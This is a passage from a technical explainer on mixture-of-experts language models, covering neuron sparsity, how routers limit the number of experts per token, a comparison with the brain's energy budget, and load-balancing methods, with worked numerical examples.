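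The share of neurons that fire depends heavily on the activation function. Luo and colleagues trained pairs of dense models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters, one using ReLU and the other SiLU. The two kinds did about equally well on benchmarks, but the ReLU models always had fewer firing neurons. More training data made the ReLU models sparser and the SiLU models denser. A larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters, reached a sparsity of 93.5%. Existing models can also be converted to ReLU. *ProSparse* (2024) reports a sparsity of 89% for LLaMA2-7B after making this switch and adding a penalty on activity, with performance comparable to the original.

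Dense models with SwiGLU or similar layers are less extreme, but they also tolerate the deletion of many neurons. The table uses the stricter 99% standard of Szatkowski and colleagues. The last column multiplies each layer's width by the fraction of neurons the model needs.

| Dense model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity | Neurons needed per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50% | 3,400 |
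| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74% | 5,600 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 14,336 | 52% | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18,944 | 61% | 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 66% | 9,500 |

Further training can also change these values. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma3-27B has the same layers as the base model but a critical sparsity of 84%, which lowers the count from 5,600 to 3,400. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) ran LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with only the top half of their neurons for each token. These models did better than versions that had half their weights permanently removed by standard pruning methods.

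The effect of model size is less clear. Park and colleagues cite *Sparsing Law* for the claim that larger models use a smaller fraction of their neurons, but Luo and colleagues found in that paper that the long-run fraction hardly depends on size. The results of Szatkowski and colleagues generally support the claim, but Qwen2.5-32B tolerates less deletion than the 14B version. The two groups studied different ranges of model size, and the models within each family that Szatkowski and colleagues tested also differ in shape and training.

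Park and colleagues' larger models only had to keep 95% of their performance, so their 85–90% is not comparable with the 50–74% in this table. Szatkowski and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they applied their own method to the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They describe the experts' sparsity as comparable to that of dense models, and in one place as higher. Some experts were much sparser than the average for their layer. OLMoE's experts were less sparse than Qwen3's. Average sparsity varied little between tasks in both MoE models but considerably in dense models.

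### A neuron the model can lose may still be active

Deletion tests measure which neurons a model can do without, but many of those neurons are still active. *MoE-Prism* (2025) reports measurements of 1,664 experts, counting each layer's experts separately. In the median expert, the top quarter of neurons accounted for 67.9% of the total absolute activation, so the other three quarters still accounted for about a third.

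That degree of concentration is not surprising either. If a neuron's activation were just the product of two independent random numbers from a bell curve centered on zero, the top quarter of neurons would carry about 66% of the total. A gated layer multiplies two numbers in every neuron, so it can produce this kind of concentration without any specialization.

A small example shows how a model can tolerate losing so much activity. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute a vector of length 1 and another 900 each contribute a vector of length 0.05, all perpendicular to one another. The small vectors make up $45/145=31\%$ of the total activation. Because they are perpendicular, their sum has a length of only $0.05\times\sqrt{900}=1.5$, compared with 10 for the sum of the large ones. Deleting the small vectors therefore changes the output by about 15%. If they instead all pointed the same way, their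 sum would have a length of 45 and would dominate the output. A researcher who ignores every neuron below a threshold is assuming that the small contributions don't point the same way.

The benchmarks can also understate the effect of a deletion. In a multiple-choice test, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write anything, so a deletion only matters if it changes which answer is most probable. Guessing also earns points, an average of 25% on a test with four options. A model that falls from 70% to 66.5% on such a test has kept 95% of its score but lost almost 8% of its advantage over guessing.

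When a model writes a long text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so small changes can accumulate. Suppose that deleting neurons changes one token in 1,000, independently of the others. A ten-token answer would come out unchanged 99% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time. (Some changes would be harmless, of course.)

Szatkowski and colleagues ran one test with generated answers, on the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B, a dense model. The reasoning version deteriorated slightly less on math problems, and moderate deletion slightly improved its factual accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, it deteriorated faster than the other version, because deletion made its answers longer and more of them hit the length limit. A neuron count based on short benchmarks would not reflect this effect. There is little evidence from long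 generation, and none of it covers routed models, so the figure of 137 routed neurons is best read as the number needed for five easy-to-score tests.

It is therefore safer to plot a model's score at several levels of deletion, with the 95% and 99% points marked, than to report a single count. The tests should include at least one task that requires long answers. The plot should be accompanied by the raw distribution of activations, which shows whether the deleted neurons were inactive or active but unnecessary.

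### Does the cap limit activity?

If the cap on computed neurons were limiting activity, most of the neurons in the selected experts should fire. Granite comes closest, needing about 3,000 of its 4,096 routed neurons even by the 95% standard. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B computes the same number of routed neurons, plus 512 in its shared expert, but needs only about 200 of them in total by that standard. The two models differ in size and much else, but the same cap on routed neurons did not lead to similar activity.

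Cheng and colleagues' training experiment suggests that there is room to spare even in small models. They trained a model with 925 million parameters in which each selected expert keeps only the quarter of its neurons with the largest gate outputs. Its average score on ten benchmarks was 45.7%, against 45.0% for an ordinary MoE with the same number of selected experts. Keeping a random quarter gave 42.8%. (The new model used half as many expert weights per token, rather than a quarter, because it still has to compute every gate output to rank the neurons.)

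They then doubled the number of selected experts, which brought the number of weights in use back up to the ordinary model's, and added a loss that spreads activity over the neurons within each expert. The score rose to 47.2%. More than half of the gain over the ordinary model came from one benchmark, WNLI, with eight more correct answers out of 71. The improvement is therefore less certain than the finding that a quarter of the neurons is enough.

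This design caps firing directly, which raised the gate outputs of the remaining neurons. In the last layer, the median gate output rose from 0.20 to 2.70. Ordinary top-k routing doesn't have this effect on the neurons inside an expert, because it limits only how many neurons are computed. The number that fire stays below that limit for other reasons, including the activation function and the training.

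The cap still restricts which neurons can fire, because they must all belong to the selected experts, whereas a dense layer allows any combination. A useful neuron in an unselected expert stays off even when thousands of computed neurons are close to zero. Li and colleagues also found that widening a dense layer lowers the share of neurons that fire but increases the number that do. A dense layer as wide as all of an MoE layer's experts combined might therefore have more firing neurons than the router would allow, but no such layer was trained in these experiments.

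## Telling a fixed ceiling from an average budget and from a cost per use

A limit on activity can work in three ways. Let $n_t$ be the number of experts that token $t$ uses in a layer, and let $T$ be the number of tokens.

A *ceiling* requires $n_t\le K$ for every token. It never varies, and it charges nothing for the experts below it. An *average budget* requires only that $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t n_t\le K$, so one token can use more experts if others use fewer. A *cost per use* sets no maximum, but adds a charge to the quantity that training minimizes:

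$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\sum_t n_t$$

An expert is then worth running only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than $\lambda$.

Suppose successive experts lower the loss on an easy token by 5, 1, 0 and 0 points, and on a hard token by 9, 6, 4 and 2. The table shows the best number of experts for each token in three short texts.

| Text | Ceiling of 2 | Average budget of 2 | Cost of 3 points per expert |
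| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One easy token, one hard | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Two easy tokens | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Two hard tokens | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

On the mixed text, the average budget and the cost per use give the same result, because the best way to use the budget is to run the experts that help most, and some cost per use would select the same ones. If the whole text becomes easier or harder, the total number of expert uses stays constant under the budget but changes under the cost per use.

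One can therefore test a real model by recording $n_t$ for every token in an easy text and a hard one. Under a ceiling, no token exceeds $K$, and one token's use doesn't affect the others. Under an average budget, $n_t$ varies between tokens, but its average is the same for both texts. If the average rises with difficulty, the model may have a cost per use, but a simple threshold on the router's scores could produce the same pattern. To tell these apart, one has to check whether the training loss includes such a cost.

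### Why top-k routing always spends its full allowance

Standard top-k routing is a ceiling that every token reaches. Zasada, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMoE*, write the selection as a list of numbers $p_i$, with $p_i=1$ for each selected expert and 0 for the rest. The router's choice then always satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i=k$$

Because this is an equation, $k$ is a minimum as well as a maximum, so even a token that needs no expert gets $k$ of them.

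In the usual formula, the experts' weights add up to one even when every expert scores poorly, so the router can't lower their total weight. Subtracting 10 from every score, for example, leaves every weight unchanged. Training doesn't adjust $k$ either, because it is a fixed whole number that the designer chose.

Tokens seem to need different numbers of experts. *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of active experts per token in OLMoE from eight to four or six and measured how each token's probability changed. It hardly changed for about 60% of tokens, mostly numbers and function words, but dropped a lot for 10–15%, which were content words. However, OLMoE was trained with eight active experts, so some of the drop may come from running it with fewer.

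### Sharing a budget between tokens

Meituan's 560-billion-parameter model LongCat-Flash uses something closer to an average budget than a fixed ceiling. Each of its 28 layers has 512 real experts and 256 *zero-computation experts*, which return their input unchanged. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a router that fills exactly 12 slots per token, any of which can go to a zero-computation expert. A token can therefore use from 0 to 12 real experts, and the designers aimed for an average of 8.

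A feedback controller keeps the average there. It adds a bias $b_i$ to each real expert's score when the router selects experts, but not when the layer computes their weights. At each training step the bias changes by

$$\Delta b_i=\mu\left(\frac{K_e}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{N}-\frac{T_i}{K\,T_{\text{all}}}\right)$$

Here $K_e=8$ is the intended average, $K=12$ is the number of slots, $N=512$ is the number of real experts, and $\mu$ sets how fast the biases change. $T_i$ is the number of tokens routed to expert $i$, out of $T_{\text{all}}$ in the batch. The first term is the expert's target share of all slots, $\frac{8}{12}\cdot\frac{1}{512}=\frac{1}{768}$. If an expert receives twice that share, its bias falls by $\mu/768$, which makes the expert less likely to be selected at the next step. The biases of the empty experts stay at zero.

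After about 20 billion training tokens, the average had settled at 8, with fluctuations of less than 1%. According to the report, the model tends to use the empty experts too little without this control. This would be expected if nothing in the loss penalizes computation.

Meituan gives the active parameters as 18.6 to 31.3 billion per token, with a mean of about 27 billion. These ends look like theoretical extremes. Each expert has $3\times6{,}144\times2{,}048=37.7$ million weights, so 12 experts in each of 28 layers hold 12.7 billion, which is exactly the difference between the two ends. A token at the bottom of the range would use no real expert in any layer, and one at the top would use 12 in every layer. (Even the first would still pass through the dense feed-forward blocks, which are each 12,288 neurons wide.)

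The measured spread is a better guide to actual use. The standard deviation of the number of real experts rose to about 3 during training. If the router picked its 12 experts at random from all 768, it would be only 1.6. The variation therefore isn't just noise, although this doesn't show that it matches what the tokens need. If the figure of 3 applies to each layer and the layers vary independently, the total number of parameters used per token would have a standard deviation of only about 0.6 billion. This would rise to 3.2 billion if a token that uses many experts in one layer did so in all of them.

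Meituan also compared this design with ordinary routing in a smaller model that uses about 6 billion parameters per token. One version always ran 8 experts per token, and the other had 12 slots per token and filled an average of 8 of them with real experts. The second version had a consistently lower validation loss for the same computation.

*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LongCat-Flash-Lite, a smaller model with the same design. For each token, it fills 12 slots from 256 real and 128 empty experts. If all are equally likely to be chosen, a token uses $12\times256/384=8$ real experts on average. The active parameters range from 2.9 to 4.5 billion. If those limits correspond to 0 and 12 real experts, an average of 8 would mean about 4.0 billion active parameters. The paper's headline figure is about 3 billion,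 which suggests either loose rounding or an average of fewer than 8 real experts per token.

The average budget may no longer hold when such a model is in use. The controller balances the average over training batches, but the router handles each token separately. If the biases stay fixed after training, an easy text can use fewer experts without a hard text using more. LongCat-Flash's average number of experts per token does differ between benchmarks. In use, the limit works more like a threshold, set by the training budget.

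*Sequence-level top-k* enforces the budget more directly. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, Wen and colleagues rank all $T\times N$ scores together and run the experts with the highest $T\cdot K$. Take two tokens, four experts and $K=2$, with invented scores that add up to one for each token:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Experts run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | **0.70** | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
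| B | **0.30** | **0.28** | **0.22** | 0.20 | 3 |

The four highest scores are in bold. Token B gets more experts because its scores are spread out, which the method treats as a sign that a token needs more computation. When Wen and colleagues set no maximum per token, OLMoE used between 1 and 18 experts on math problems. They also tested a version that limits each token to $K+2$ experts.

They fine-tuned OLMoE with each kind of routing and averaged the scores on five tasks covering math, programming, summarization and law. The two methods have the same nominal budget in each row.

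| Average experts per token | Standard top-k | Sequence-level top-k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 22.0 |

Sharing the budget helped most when the budget was small. It also helped more on short answers than on long ones. On math answers of fewer than 50 tokens, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 63.7%, but on answers of 150 to 250 tokens the two methods tied at about 25%.

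A model that generates one token at a time can't rank scores for tokens that don't exist yet, so Wen and colleagues store the scores of all earlier tokens. At step $m$, the new token runs each expert whose score is among the top $m\cdot K$ so far. This rule doesn't guarantee their claim that the total number of experts run never exceeds $m\cdot K$. Suppose $K=1$ and the first token has scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. It runs one expert. If the second token has scores of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, it has the two highest scores so far and runs two experts. The total is then three, which exceeds the budget of two. The method can't undo the first token's use of an expert, so the budget holds at best on average.

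Expert-choice routing instead fixes the load on each expert. For tokens to use $k$ experts on average, each of the $N$ experts picks $kT/N$ of the $T$ tokens in a batch. With eight tokens, four experts and $k=1$, every expert takes two tokens, but one token might use all four experts while another uses none. This is an average budget with equal work for every expert. Li notes that the method guarantees balance but fits poorly with generating text one token at a time, because an expert has to compare a whole batch of tokens before choosing. Most language models therefore kept top-k.

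### Learning the number of experts

Several designs let training decide how many experts a token uses. ReMoE passes the router's scores through a ReLU and runs every expert whose result is above zero. In Wen and colleagues' tests on small models trained from scratch, it did slightly better than top-k at the same intended sparsity, averaging 39.2 against 38.5 in one comparison and 39.5 against 38.8 in another. Sequence-level top-k did better still, at 40.3 and 40.0. ReMoE is less suited to models that already have a top-k router. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a Qwen model was fine-tuned, ReMoE scored below standard routing on four of five tasks, with 17 points against 30 on translation.

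ProbMoE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, gives each expert a selection probability $p_i$ and assigns every possible set $S$ of experts a probability in proportion to

$$\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-p_i)$$

ProbMoE considers only sets of experts whose size is within a chosen range, such as 4 to 8. During training it samples a set, so it also uses combinations other than the most probable one. After training it uses the most probable set, which consists of every expert with $p_i$ above one half. If the number of such experts is outside the range, it uses the nearest permitted number of top-scoring experts. ProbMoE therefore has a fixed floor and ceiling and can use any number of experts between them, but it has no average budget and no penalty per use.

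For OLMoE, this reduced the average number of experts by 15–20%. Accuracy hardly changed on law and translation but fell by 1.8 points on grade-school math. For the Qwen model, the average was exactly three of the usual four experts on all three tasks, so the number probably hardly varied from token to token.

Zhao and colleagues also compared models at equal average computation on the math task. With about five experts per token, ProbMoE scored 44.5% and a conventionally trained model scored 38.6%. But the conventional model was trained with a fixed eight experts, which put it at a disadvantage with five, so a model trained with a fixed five would have been a better comparison. With eight experts, the conventional model scored 45.9%.

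SoftMoE learns how to divide a budget between layers. In a model with $L$ layers and a total budget of $K$, layer $l$ gets

$$k_l=1+\pi_l\,(K-L)$$

where the learned shares $\pi_l$ add up to one. Every layer therefore keeps at least one expert's worth, and any increase in one layer comes out of the others. In the ten-layer models that Zasada and colleagues trained, the last three layers ended up with about half of the total. With a budget of 20, that is about 3.3 per layer at the end and 1.4 in each of the first seven.

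But $k_l$ sets the sum of the experts' weights, not the number of experts that run. SoftMoE gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1 and runs those whose weight exceeds a threshold. Suppose $k_l=1$ and the threshold is 0.1. A token with weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 runs one expert, and a token with four weights of 0.25 runs four, so computation can grow without exceeding the budget.

This happened when Zasada and colleagues set the threshold so that the models would initially run about $k$ experts per token. In one pair of models with $k=1$ and no division between layers, the average rose to more than 3.6 during training. These models had a hard maximum of 4 and averaged 3.7 and 3.8 in use, so most tokens must have been at or near the ceiling. As with LongCat-Flash before the controller, a model that isn't penalized for using experts can drift toward using more of them.

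The improvements over fixed top-k were small. On one of the two training corpora, a model that used an average of 1.96 experts had a loss of 2.76, compared with 2.79 for a fixed 2. On the other, a model that used an average of 3.76 experts had a loss of 2.20, the same as with a fixed 4. The largest improvement, from 2.75 to 2.70, was in one of the models that stayed close to the ceiling of 4 experts. Saving experts on easy tokens can't explain much of that improvement, and the smoother router may have helped more.

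### Which tokens get more experts

Designers of these methods usually attribute the variation to difficulty, with hard tokens getting more experts than easy ones. Some evidence supports this. Wen and colleagues found that tokens used more experts where the model was uncertain about what came next, such as at "therefore" or the dollar sign that opens a formula. A plus sign used fewer. With their method, later tokens in an answer also used more experts than earlier ones.

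But the patterns differ between models. In LongCat-Flash's first layer, punctuation, numbers and function words used fewer real experts, though the pattern was less clear in its last layer. In ProbMoE, punctuation, rare tokens and word fragments used more experts than average, and numerals used fewer.

Results on math don't fit well with the idea that routers use more experts for harder tokens. LongCat-Flash used fewer experts on mathematical text than on English, and ProbMoE's version of OLMoE used the fewest on math out of three tasks, even though math was where it lost the most accuracy from using fewer experts. A router selects experts using only its own scores, which may reflect how familiar a token looks rather than how much it would gain from another expert. A high expert count is therefore not a reliable measure of how difficult a token is for the model.

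### Charging for each use

None of the language models above is trained with a loss that penalizes each expert it runs. Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-like Processing Pathways Form in Models with Heterogeneous Experts*, added such a penalty to a much smaller network to find out why brain regions organize into pathways. A shorter account, *Brain-Like Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025), gives the details. Each of the three layers had three experts: a recurrent network with 32 units, another with 16, and a skip connection that performs no computation. The models learned 82 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding to one signal and ignoring another, with over 90% accuracy.

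Cook and colleagues measured a path's complexity by multiplying each expert's squared size by its router weight and summing the results over the layers. If the router gives a weight of 0.80 to the large expert (size 32) and 0.18 to the small one (size 16), a layer contributes $0.80\times32^2+0.18\times16^2=865$. With weights of 0.05 and 0.34, it contributes 138. The routing cost encouraged the models to use the simpler experts.

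Experts of different sizes did not produce stable pathways on their own. When Cook and colleagues trained the network five times without a routing cost, the complexity of the path for a given task varied from run to run. The paths became repeatable when the researchers added the cost and scaled it by performance, so that the cost was smaller while a model was still doing badly at a task. The full paper lists a third constraint, switching off experts at random during training.

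With the cost, harder tasks also tended to use more computation. Cook and colleagues measured difficulty independently by counting the training steps a separate network needed to learn each task. The correlation between difficulty and path complexity was 0.12 without the cost and 0.62 with the scaled cost. Hard tasks first moved to complex experts and later shifted to simpler ones, much as some animal skills depend on the cortex more during learning than afterward.

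These are small recurrent networks, and their router blends the experts by weight, so the usage penalty exists only in the training loss. Comparing them with the network trained without the penalty is still useful because it isolates the penalty's effect. Without it, routing did not reliably match computation to difficulty.

### How the brain's limit compares

The cortex has both an average budget (its shared energy supply) and a cost per use (the energy of each spike). The table compares the cortex with two kinds of routing.

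| | Cortex | Standard top-k | LongCat-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is limited | Energy | Experts, and so computation | Average number of real experts |
| Over what span | The whole cortex, continuously | One token in one layer | A training batch, in each layer |
| Can one part use less so that another can use more? | Yes, between regions | No, each token always uses $k$ | Yes, between tokens |
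| Does a silent neuron save anything? | Yes, the energy for its spikes | No, if its expert runs | No, if its expert runs |
| What do unused units still need? | Energy to stay at rest | Memory | Memory, except for empty experts |

The analogy with the brain is strongest at the level of design. Running more experts takes more time and electricity, so a developer who picks $k$ has to weigh these against accuracy. Evolution arguably made a similar trade-off between energy and information. Models with a shared budget are a closer match. LongCat-Flash can use fewer experts on one token and more on another, somewhat as the cortex shifts energy toward the regions that a task needs.

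The developer makes this trade-off once, for all tokens, and nothing in standard top-k routing then encourages lower computation. In a brain, a quiet neuron leaves energy for others at that moment, whereas a neuron near zero inside a selected expert normally takes as much computation as a strongly active one. A penalty on activations, like the one used in *ProSparse*, is closer to the energy used by a spike, and it works in a dense model without a router.

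This last difference matters most for readability. The energy argument predicts sparse codes because each active neuron uses energy, but top-k routing adds no penalty for an extra active neuron in an expert that is already running. A model limited in the same way as the cortex would need a penalty for each neuron that fires, a budget shared by many tokens, and a penalty for keeping idle neurons.

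## Checking what load balancing equalizes

Top-k routing fixes how many experts each token uses, but it doesn't prevent every token from using the same ones. If OLMoE's router sent all tokens to the same 8 of the 64 experts in each layer, the number of neurons computed per token wouldn't change, but the other 56 experts would never run.

Load balancing evens out how often each expert runs over many tokens. The cortex's energy limit doesn't require neurons to share the firing evenly. By Lennie's arithmetic, the same few neurons could do all the firing without exceeding the energy supply.

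### Why a few experts take over

When training starts, the experts are random, and those that happen to get slightly higher router scores receive more tokens. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes, because the other tokens give its weights no gradient (the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss). The popular experts improve faster, so the router learns to score them higher, and they receive even more tokens. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, call this a self-perpetuating cycle. Its end state, in which the router uses only a few experts, is known as expert collapse.

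Imbalance also wastes hardware. Developers spread the experts over many processors, and the processors whose experts receive few tokens sit idle while the others finish. Keeping them all busy requires an even load across the tokens they handle together, which is much stricter than the requirement for avoiding collapse, that the load be even over a long stretch of training.

### The standard loss

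Let $f_i$ be the share of all selections that go to expert $i$, so the shares add up to one. A natural measure of imbalance is $\sum_i f_i^2$, which is smallest, at $1/N$, when all $N$ shares are equal. But training can't reduce this sum directly. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tiny change in a router score usually changes no selection, so the gradient of $f_i$ is zero almost everywhere.

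The standard loss therefore replaces one of the two factors with $P_i$, the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ before selection. This changes smoothly with the scores:

$$L_{\text{bal}}=\alpha N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Training adds this to the prediction loss, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The factor $N$ makes the sum come out at 1 for even use, whatever the number of experts. Take four experts with top-1 routing, and let $f$ and $P$ be equal:

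| Use of the experts | $f_i$ and $P_i$ | $N\sum f_iP_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | $4\times4\times0.0625=1$ |
| One favorite | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | $4\times(0.49+3\times0.01)=2.08$ |
| Collapsed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | $4\times1=4$ |

Since $f$ acts as a constant, the whole gradient passes through $P$. Let $p_{t,j}$ be the probability that the router gives expert $j$ for token $t$. With $T$ tokens, the gradient for that expert's score is

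$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial s_{t,j}}=\frac{\alpha N}{T}\,p_{t,j}\Big(f_j-\sum_i f_i\,p_{t,i}\Big)$$

In the second row of the table, the sum in the brackets is 0.52 for a typical token. Without the factor $\alpha/T$, the gradient is $4\times0.7\times(0.7-0.52)=0.50$ for the favorite and $4\times0.1\times(0.1-0.52)=-0.17$ for each of the others. Training moves scores against the gradient, so the favorite's score falls and the other three scores rise.

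Balanced routing is not the global minimum of this loss, as Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) mention in an appendix to *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*. Suppose there are two experts and four tokens, and the router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.51 for three of the tokens and 0.01 for the fourth. Expert 1 then has 75% of the selections but an average probability of only 0.385, and the sum is $2\times(0.75\times0.385+0.25\times0.615)=0.885$. This is lower than when the experts are selected equally often, which always gives exactly 1.

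The gradient still points in the right direction here, because it lowers the overused expert's score. But that score is only slightly higher than expert 2's for the three tokens, so one training step could move all three to expert 2, which would then have every token and raise the sum to about 1.26. The loss is useful for the direction of its gradient, but a logged value near 1 doesn't prove that the experts are evenly used.

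The expected value also depends on how $f$ is defined. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) defines $f_i$ as the fraction of *tokens* that use expert $i$. Those fractions add up to $k$, so the value under even use is $k$ instead of 1.

### Why the span of averaging matters

Training software usually splits each batch into micro-batches that fit on the hardware. If it computes $f$ separately for each micro-batch, the loss penalizes uneven use of the experts within each one. Tokens in a micro-batch often come from the same kind of text, so this penalty pushes the router to spread each kind of text over all the experts.

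Suppose one micro-batch contains code and the next contains legal text. The router gives four experts average probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on code, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 on legal text. With top-1 routing, the code tokens are split equally between experts 1 and 2, and the legal tokens equally between experts 3 and 4.

| How $f$ is computed | $f$ while training on code | $N\sum f_iP_i$ | Gradient for experts 1 and 3 |
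| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within the micro-batch | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 0.16 and −0.16 |
| Over both micro-batches | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 and 0 |

The first method pushes code away from experts 1 and 2 during training, even though all four experts have equal work overall. The second method allows the division of labor to stay as it is.

*φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as statistical bias. For any quantity, the average of its square equals the square of its average plus its variance. A loss that squares each batch's usage and then averages the results therefore penalizes both long-run imbalance and variation between batches, part of which may be specialization.

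In an appendix to *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) use this effect to explain why early models such as OpenMoE showed little specialization by domain. Qwen3 instead computes $f$ over the whole batch, and Xu and colleagues cite experiments by the Qwen team as evidence that experts then specialize.

Measurements by Xu and colleagues show how much local imbalance the looser rule permits. In a vision model from the Qwen3 family, each token uses 8 of 128 experts, so under an even load each expert would process 6.25% of tokens. They looked for experts that the router selected at least 30 percentage points more often on math problems than on general instructions, and found them mostly in the middle layers. Each of these experts must therefore process at least 30% of the math tokens, almost five times the even load. Comparing this model with OpenMoE doesn't isolate the effect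 of the balancing method, because the two differ in many other ways.

### Balancing with a bias instead of a loss

The gradient of the balancing loss also passes through the rest of the network. Jiang and colleagues ask whether a feed-forward layer near the input should really change its weights to help balance the experts nine layers later. Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek avoided this problem in 2024 with biases $b_i$ that affect only which experts the router selects, like those in LongCat-Flash. After each batch, each bias changes by a fixed step $u$:

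$$b_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}b_i-u & \text{if expert } i \text{ had more than the even load}\\ b_i+u & \text{if it had less}\end{cases}$$

They used $u=0.001$. No gradient passes through the biases.

Suppose a token scores 0.30 for an overloaded expert and 0.29 for an underloaded one. The gap shrinks by 0.002 per step, so the token switches at the sixth step if the loads stay uneven. A token with a gap of 0.20 would take more than a hundred steps. Tokens with the smallest gaps therefore switch first, and the biases usually settle before the others switch.

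Han and Zhong show that this rule approximately solves an assignment problem. Let $x_{t,i}$ be 1 if token $t$ uses expert $i$ and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

$$\text{maximize}\ \sum_{t,i}s_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_{t,i}=k,\qquad \sum_t x_{t,i}=\frac{kT}{N}$$

The first constraint is top-k routing and the second is perfect balance. The biases make crowded experts less likely to be selected. Solving the problem fully for every layer and batch would take too long, so the bias rule takes one quick step toward the solution each time.

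Han and Zhong prove that, in a simplified case where the scores never change, tokens move only from overloaded to underloaded experts, and loads stay roughly even once they become so. When scores vary randomly, the total shortfall from the optimum grows only logarithmically over time if the step size follows a suitable schedule. These guarantees cover balance and the router's scores, not how well the model predicts text.

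DeepSeek used the rule to train both V3 and V4. The biases are the same for every token in the batch, so they can't balance each micro-batch separately, and experts can still specialize. But according to Neitemeier and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 also uses a small balancing loss within each sequence. A bias in a model's configuration file therefore doesn't prove that its developers left local imbalance alone.

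### Running averages and quantiles

φ-balancing keeps a loss but replaces the current batch's $f$ with a running average of the router's probabilities. After each batch, this average $m$ becomes $(1-\eta)m+\eta P$, where $\eta$ sets how quickly it changes. In the version that Chen and colleagues recommend, the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_i P_i\,(\log m_i+1)$$

In the example with code and legal text, suppose every expert's average starts at 0.25 and $\eta=0.1$. A batch of code raises the average to 0.265 for experts 1 and 2 and lowers it to 0.235 for the other two. The next batch, of legal text, brings all four averages back to within 0.002 of 0.25. The penalties stay nearly equal, so the two kinds of text can keep using separate experts.

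However, the method evens out the experts' average probabilities, not the number of tokens each expert gets. If three tokens give expert 1 a probability of 0.6 and a fourth gives it 0.2, the average is one half, but expert 1 still gets three of the four tokens. Chen and colleagues report more even loads than with the standard loss over 10,000 training steps, so this gap may not matter much in practice.

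Kimi K3 uses *quantile balancing*, which Jianlin Su proposed in February 2026 in a blog post that is available in English as part of *MoE World Tour*. It starts from the same assignment problem but replaces the fixed step. With hundreds of experts, a small step adapts slowly and a large one makes the load oscillate, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains. Quantile balancing calculates the bias directly:

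1. For each token $t$, find the cutoff $\tau_t$, the $(k+1)$-th highest score with the current biases included.
2. For each expert $i$, compute the margin $\tau_t-s_{t,i}$, which is the bias the expert would need to be selected for that token.
3. Set $b_i$ so that a fraction $k/N$ of the expert's margins lie below it.

Suppose there are eight tokens, four experts and $k=1$, so each expert should get two tokens. If an expert's margins are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, any bias between 0.2 and 0.4 gives it exactly two tokens. In K3, each expert should get 16/896 of the tokens, or 1.8%. The balance is only approximate, because all the biases change at once, which moves the cutoffs, and because they apply to the next batch rather than the one the margins came from.

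The calculation needs margins from the whole batch, but each machine holds only part of it. Averaging the machines' own quantiles gives the wrong answer. If one machine has margins of 1, 2 and 9 and another has 6, 7 and 8, their medians are 2 and 7, which average 4.5, but the median of all six margins is 6.5. K3's developers instead add up histograms from all the machines, which gives the quantile to within the width of a bar. Neitemeier and colleagues find the exact value with two rounds of counting, one for the first eight bits of each 16-bit margin and one for the last eight.

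### What balance costs

Neitemeier and colleagues compared several methods on a model with 7.5 billion parameters that uses 6 of 256 experts per token, training each version on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the load of the busiest expert in the worst layer, as a multiple of the even load. The last column gives the average prediction error on six benchmarks, in bits per byte.

| Balancing method | Busiest expert, whole batch | Busiest expert, micro-batch | Error |
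| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantiles averaged across machines | 1.92 | 6.96 | 0.678 |
| Exact quantiles | 1.74 | 6.38 | 0.657 |
| Exact quantiles and standard loss per micro-batch | 1.71 | 5.71 | 0.685 |
| Exact quantiles and load-error injection | 1.60 | 4.49 | 0.676 |

Load-error injection, the paper's alternative to the standard loss, adds each expert's load error in the micro-batch directly to the gradient for that expert's score.

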